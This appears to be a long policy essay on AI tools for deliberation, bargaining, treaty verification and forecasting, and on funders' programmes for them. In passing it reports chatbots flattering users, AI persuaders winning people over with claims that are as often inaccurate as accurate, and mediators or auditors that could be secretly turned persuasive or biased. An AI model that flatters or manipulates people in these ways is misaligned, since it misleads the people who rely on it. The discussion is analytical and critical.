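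Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six LLMs, either about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered or, in a control group, about travel. Among those who discussed policy, average opinion on 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chatbots did not. One possible reason is that chatbots flatter their users, whereas people in a deliberative poll have to listen to opponents.

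Similar shifts don't prove that a chatbot used legitimate means, because one that invented statistics to push people towards the polls' conclusions would also score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

AI is very good at persuading people when asked to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of people at changing strangers' views on British policy. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

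The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though a vote or signed agreement may come well before then.

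The chatbots in DeliberationBench acted as discussion partners, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to persuade. Whoever writes a mediator's instructions could therefore turn a helpful system into a persuasive one, and the group might not notice. Checking whether the mediator's claims are accurate and balanced would detect manipulation better than asking participants whether they felt manipulated.

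### Why worthwhile agreements fail

Unlike a shared statement, a bargain obliges people to give something up. Fearon's account of why states fight when both would be better off settling also helps explain why other bargains fail. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to the first state (60 − 10) and 30 to the second (40 − 10), so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70.

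They may fight anyway. Each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate them, so its rival discounts even honest statements. A state may also distrust its rival's promises. If the first state expects to grow stronger, it can accept 60 today and demand 80 in five years, so the second may prefer to fight now.

A confidential AI mediator appears to solve the problem of private information, since each side can tell it their limit without the other side finding out. For example, if a seller would accept 60 and a buyer would pay 100, the mediator asks both for their limits and sets the price halfway between them.

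| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 100 (true) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 100 (true) | 95 | 35 | 5 |
| 60 (true) | 85 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 85 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each side gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, there is no deal and they lose a gain of 40. Confidentiality doesn't help, because the price still depends on what each side reports.

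In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a cleverer pricing rule can't fully solve this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own limit, where the limits are independent and could fall anywhere within known, overlapping ranges. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- A deal happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
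- Each side does best by being honest, provided the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the deal.

The loss can be fairly small. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure captures about 84% of the available gains. Splitting the difference can match this if both sides shade their reports in the right way. The buyer above would report 75 and the seller 65, and they would trade at 70. But the two sides reach no deal if their limits are less than 25 apart, so a seller at 60 and a buyer at 80 would miss a gain of 20.

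The theorem applies to an AI mediator however intelligent or discreet it is. But AI can change the situation so that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. If the seller lets it inspect the accounts, it can confirm that a claimed cost of 90 is false, and the information is no longer private. It can also search for bargains over several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, which may create gains large enough for the parties to reach a deal despite some exaggeration. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* accepts that lying to a mediator will sometimes help the liar, and aims for designs in which it seldom helps much.

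Forethought suggests enforcing promises through cheap AI arbitration, with money held in escrow (controlled by a third party) and paid out according to the ruling. This could work well for a late delivery, but it would do much less for Fearon's rising state, which can't put its future army in escrow.

### AI agents that bargain for people

AI can also assist or represent one party in a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes advisers, coaches and delegates. A user can ignore bad advice, but a delegate that misunderstands its user may accept a bad deal before the user can intervene.

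The evidence on negotiation is much thinner than on deliberation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested AI agents as buyers and sellers haggling over real consumer products. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In a market like that, people with weaker agents would lose money to people with stronger ones. But the agents had no real customers, so the experiment can't show whether delegation helps people reach agreements they would otherwise have missed, or whether they would be happy with the terms.

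Habermolt's results suggest another problem, because a delegate that guesses its user's lowest acceptable price can directly cost that person money. On a public question, a delegate that guesses its user's opinion adds only one distorted opinion among many. Forethought considers the problem of making a delegate serve someone's deeper interests, rather than seek their immediate approval, unsolved. It recommends starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as those over an office's temperature.

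### Inspectors that reveal one fact

Many agreements fail because checking compliance would expose too much. A country might accept a limit on the size of its AI training runs, for example, but refuse to let a rival's inspectors read its computer logs. Structured transparency would let the rival learn only whether the country had kept to the limit.

In Forethought's design, the two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads all the relevant records, asks for any that seem to be missing, and answers the questions in a report to both sides. It also states how confident it is that it had full access and that nobody tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data.

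The inspected side needs to know that nothing beyond the agreed answers gets out. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the other side can keep asking questions, because 20 questions, each chosen in light of the previous answers, can identify one item among about a million. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and block hidden channels, such as the wording or timing of the report. The inspecting side also needs to know that the records are real and complete. Auditing every log in a declared data centre reveals nothing about an undeclared one, so traditional intelligence gathering and physical inspection would still matter.

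Both sides also have to trust the auditor. They could examine its code and test it together, but they would still need proof that the machine being used is running that code. Some commercial chips can produce a signed record of the software they run, but researchers with physical access to such machines have repeatedly broken these protections. This is a serious weakness when one party owns the building where the machine is kept. The model's developer might also have trained it to favour one side.

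An auditor that checks 100 sites every week and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would make about one false accusation a week, which is enough to wreck many treaties.

Verifying something without revealing its secrets has worked in at least one narrow case. In 2016, a Princeton-led team used small metal cubes to show that a neutron test, intended for nuclear warheads, could confirm that two objects matched without revealing their design. The test involved no AI, and it compared physical objects, whereas an AI auditor would read through an organisation's files. For AI auditors, Forethought offers mostly designs and suggestions for prototypes. It considers the most useful versions technically difficult because they must be so reliable, and suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

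Checking a government's public claims against its internal records is closer to practical. Oversight bodies already have legal access to some of these records, and a person can review anything important that the AI flags. Forethought says routine checks might have caught failures like the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

### Helping the wrong people cooperate

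Anything that helps people cooperate can also help them do so at others' expense. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise, AI developers collude against the public, or a small group plan a coup. Like honest negotiators, plotters have to find one another without revealing themselves, and each has to trust the rest not to inform or defect. Confidential matchmaking and verification would help with both problems.

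More credible commitments would also make some threats more effective. A blackmailer's victim may refuse to pay because nothing prevents a second demand. If the blackmailer could prove that the stolen files would be destroyed after payment, the victim would have more reason to pay, which would make blackmail more attractive.

Forethought therefore opposes speeding up coordination technology indiscriminately and favours versions that help defenders more than attackers. The examples it considers safer include open facilitation and "charter tech", which looks for ways that people could abuse an organisation's rules. Even charter tech can be misused, since someone who finds a loophole could exploit it instead of closing it. Forethought proposes making such tools transparent and available to everyone, so that the people at risk can find the loophole too. It also expects someone to build these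 technologies anyway, probably with less care.

Wide access is a good reply because small groups already find it easier to organise than large ones. Suppose five firms fix prices and gain £10 million each, while a million customers lose £80 each. The customers lose £80 million in total and the firms gain only £50 million, but no single customer has much reason to fight over £80. A tool that cheaply organised a million people would change the balance far more than one that helped five executives talk.

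But the customers first have to know that the cartel exists, and if the firms use the software in secret, access to the same software won't help the customers find out. Equal access helps even less against a coup, which may succeed before anyone else has time to organise. Access may not stay equal either, since Forethought expects wealthy users to benefit most from tools that need a lot of computing power.

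The greatest danger comes from tools that hide the agreement itself. A treaty inspector can keep a country's data secret while everyone knows that the treaty exists and who signed it, but a cartel needs to hide the deal too. Requiring users of a confidential auditor to disclose publicly who they are and what they are using it for would preserve most of the benefit for treaties and make the auditor much less useful to conspirators. This rule wouldn't stop people who can run their own copy of the auditor. Forethought says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are safest to build.

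## Funding calls and projects so far

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and X runs the most prolific AI note writer. Philanthropic funders have worked on a much smaller scale and have mostly paid for prototypes, prizes and forecasting research. One of the largest closed its forecasting programme in early 2026.

### A fellowship for building prototypes

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) develops projects and new organisations to reduce large-scale risks. In *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, it announced a 12-week programme running from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF described the programme as something between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows were to pick a tool for coordination or for working out what is true, draw up a roadmap and build a prototype, with advice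 from specialists. At the end they would present their work to possible funders, including FLF, which was prepared to keep supporting some projects or help turn them into organisations.

Twelve weeks is long enough to build a working prototype and find out whether anyone wants it, but far too short to earn a reputation or change an institution's habits. That slower work is what AI is least likely to make obsolete, so the value of a fellowship like this depends heavily on what happens to the projects afterwards.

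The note writer built by Nathan Young and Robert Gordon has the clearest early record. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes how it worked in 2025. When enough X users had asked for a note on a post, the program sent the post to Perplexity, an AI search service, and a Claude model drafted a note from the results. The program then checked that the text of the cited page supported the note. Final filters rejected notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agreed with the post, and notes claiming that something had not happened.

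The last filter dealt with the model's persistent tendency to say that an event hadn't occurred on the basis of only a handful of search results. Young's instructions give the example of a rumour that President Trump had died. A bad note called the rumour false, while a good one said only that Trump had been seen golfing on 29 August 2025 and linked to a report that fully supported this.

One of the program's notes was the first AI-written note that X displayed. The program's notes got more than 700,000 views in three weeks, though views don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Young called the program "mediocre" at that stage and said X was limiting how often it could post. Young also doubted that the work would have happened without money from FLF and, separately, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

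Young hoped to raise money for an organisation that would improve the AI note writer and take the Community Notes algorithm to other platforms. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing most of the visible notes. Indicator describes the accounts that led in May as anonymous, so it is hard to credit their output to any particular grant. It looks like X would have built its tool without any grant. X had already allowed AI writers, so someone else would probably have written the first AI note soon afterwards. An independent writer could still be a useful check on X's.

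Polis 2.0 and Chord are tools for groups. In Polis, participants vote on short statements written by other participants. The software sorts people into groups that vote alike, then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement to find those that every group supports. Suppose one group has 90 members and another has 10. A statement accepted by 90% of the first group and 10% of the second has 82% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement accepted by 70% of each group has less support overall, but scores 0.49. Taiwan used the original Polis in 2015 to help work out rules for Uber, and version 2.0 adds AI to help organisers make sense of larger consultations. Chord is meant to help a group settle on a decision. There doesn't seem to be a controlled test showing that groups decide better with either tool.

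### Prizes for investigating hard questions

In 2026, FLF moved on to a competition, with about $200,000 set aside for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. In its *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, FLF asked for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge that other people could check and extend. Entrants had until 19 July to try their methods on three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you.

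The question of where COVID-19 came from shows why this is difficult. In a 2024 debate with $100,000 at stake, two well-prepared people argued for 15 hours and reached opposite conclusions. Both judges decided firmly that the virus had come from animals. Yet across six separate calculations of the odds from the same evidence, the highest estimate was about 10²³ times the lowest. A seventh estimate from an AI would add little, so FLF wanted a map of the argument showing which pieces of evidence most affect the conclusion and where people disagree about them.

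Under the competition's *Judging Criteria*, judges assess whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case, and whether it helps meaningfully more than the best AI research tools already on sale. The second criterion is good because it directly addresses the worry that general AI products will make specialised tools redundant. But a judge's impression that a tool would help is weaker evidence than an experiment in which people use it.

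FLF also plans to use such tools itself, and says good ones could influence how it directs millions of dollars a year. It also has researchers working on the subject. One of them, Oliver Sourbut, is offering to mentor projects on group reasoning and negotiation at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to his MATS page.

### Coefficient Giving's call

The largest sum announced specifically for this work came from Coefficient Giving, a major philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It planned to spend $8–10 million through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. A typical grant would be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years.

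The forecasting half concerned questions that need judgement, such as the risk from an untested technology, where there is too little data for an ordinary statistical model. Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts to be more relevant as well as more accurate. Knowing that a candidate's chance of winning has risen from 45% to 60% rarely helps anyone decide what to do. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can choose the tax. The funder therefore also invited proposals for tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast or break a vague question into measurable parts.

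The other half covered research into when AI models reason well, and tools such as fact checkers and argument analysers. Coefficient Giving expected companies to fix obvious faults, such as invented court cases, because those drive customers away. It was more worried about subtle errors that don't hurt sales. Mild flattery can please users, for example, so companies may profit from models that agree with people who are wrong. The funder also wanted experiments on how much better informed people are after using an AI model, which are missing from the evidence on fact checkers.

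Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more of it. But it expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best superforecasters soon, and by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI forecasters were probably already as good. Grants aimed only at accuracy would therefore probably have sped up progress only slightly. The work on relevance and explanation looks like a better use of the money, because a more accurate model may still answer the wrong question.

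The funder considered the risk that its grants would speed up AI in general, for example by producing training data or new benchmarks for companies to compete on. It judged the net effect more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the projects would apply existing models rather than fundamentally improve them. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and tried to exclude work that would encourage deception or independent action by AI.

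The argument about modest sums is only partly convincing. Coefficient Giving hoped that public evaluations would start a "race to the top" among developers, so it was counting on small grants to influence large companies. Such a race seems safe when companies compete to flatter users less, but it is harder to be sure about forecasting, because improving it could also make a system better at planning.

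### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Applications closed on schedule in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says key forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure or names any projects chosen from the call.

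Coefficient Giving is still interested in the subject. In March, CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised a call from the funder for courses, fellowships and events that listed both AI for epistemics and forecasting. Moving forecasting grants into a general AI fund could make them harder to win, since forecasting projects may have to compete with safety research for the same money.

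### Has forecasting changed decisions?

In the spring of 2026, a trader once ranked first on the prediction market Manifold argued that philanthropists should stop paying for forecasting altogether. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts the effective altruism movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. The essay argues that forecasters can't point to decisions that were demonstrably better because of their work, whereas charities can point to hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria. The trader also argues that if forecasts were really useful, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions instead of putting so much money into platforms and software.

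Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and had advised senior US national security officials, though he could share few details. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament expected most existing AI benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Rosenberg said these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to launch a call for better benchmarks.

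That was a real decision, and the forecasts plausibly influenced it. But the decision-maker was a philanthropic funder that already believed in forecasting, so the example is little evidence that forecasts would influence ministers or generals. Confidentiality is a fair reason for withholding details, but it means outsiders can't check the example. In the discussion, someone from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said they knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions and were working on one.

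Influence can also be harmful. Another commenter objected that superforecasters in a 2023 tournament gave only a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, and that advice based on such figures might have made companies' safety policies worse. Whether or not 1% is too low, a list of officials who read a forecast doesn't show that the forecast helped them. Rosenberg admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that the field's impact has fallen far short of Rosenberg's hopes.

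Most of the disputed money paid for human forecasting, so its record doesn't settle what AI forecasters can do. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and to let officials ask their own questions using confidential documents. This would help a lot if officials ignore forecasts because they arrive late or answer the wrong question, but much less if it's because officials prefer advice from people they know.

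### Other funders and the sums involved

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has funded smaller projects. Its *Request for Proposals* on automating research and forecasting lists earlier grants for a forecasting assistant, an experiment in which AI agents debate before forecasting, and a system for judging whether scientific findings will replicate. A later round covered forecasting and tools for verifying knowledge, with a deadline of 31 May 2026 according to fundsforNGOs.

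By autumn the emphasis had moved to coordination. Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* invited tools for deliberation and cooperation, and ways for AI agents to monitor one another. It warned that anything that makes cooperation easier can also help people collude. Applications were due by 31 October. According to the round's overview, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, Foresight offers grants, computing power and office space, and favours people who will work in person in San Francisco or Berlin.

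EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will focus on AI safety and governance but also support forecasting. Its managers expect a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and want to prepare the field to absorb it.

| Programme | Money announced | Money granted |
|---|---|---|
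| FLF fellowship, 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | No total in the announcement |
| FLF competition, 2026 | About $200,000 in prizes | No awards in the announcement |
| Coefficient Giving's call | $8–10 million, later reduced | No awards in the closing notices |
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, 2025 | Not a single call | About $15.9 million by one count, for all forecasting |
| Foresight, research and forecasting | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total funding | Two grantees named, without amounts |
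| Foresight, coordination, 2026 | Typically $30,000–100,000 per grant | Decisions due around the end of January 2027 |

These sums can't simply be added up, because Foresight's annual total includes funding for automating scientific research, and the Forecasting Fund also paid for human tournaments and platforms.

### How many people should work on this?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in March 2025 that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications, and that the share could reasonably pass half later. They argue that the area is neglected relative to its importance and that work in it could direct a great deal of AI labour. They also think many people can work on it in parallel, whereas people in politics often compete for a few influential positions.

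80,000 Hours is more cautious and recommends working in the field only sometimes, because nobody yet knows which work will be most useful and some of it could do harm. In a post introducing its guide, Qureshi proposes that "something like a few hundred" particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people enter the field. They could prepare the way for others if it proves promising.

These proposals differ less than they seem to. In a field of 1,000 people, 30% would be 300. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also count a wider range of work than 80,000 Hours, which counts only people who work on tools for decision-making. Their range includes automated AI safety research and defences against pandemics. A safety researcher who starts recording examples of the job done well, to train future AI systems, would be contributing without changing careers.

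MacAskill is cautious about how many people the newer causes can employ now, and the budgets support his caution. If one person costs $200,000 a year, including computing and overheads, then 300 people cost $60 million a year. Coefficient Giving's call, at its original upper limit of $10 million, would have paid for 50 people for one year. Most of the few hundred would therefore need jobs in companies, universities or government. That may be fine, since a civil servant who gets a department to use a good forecasting tool could do more than another team building one.
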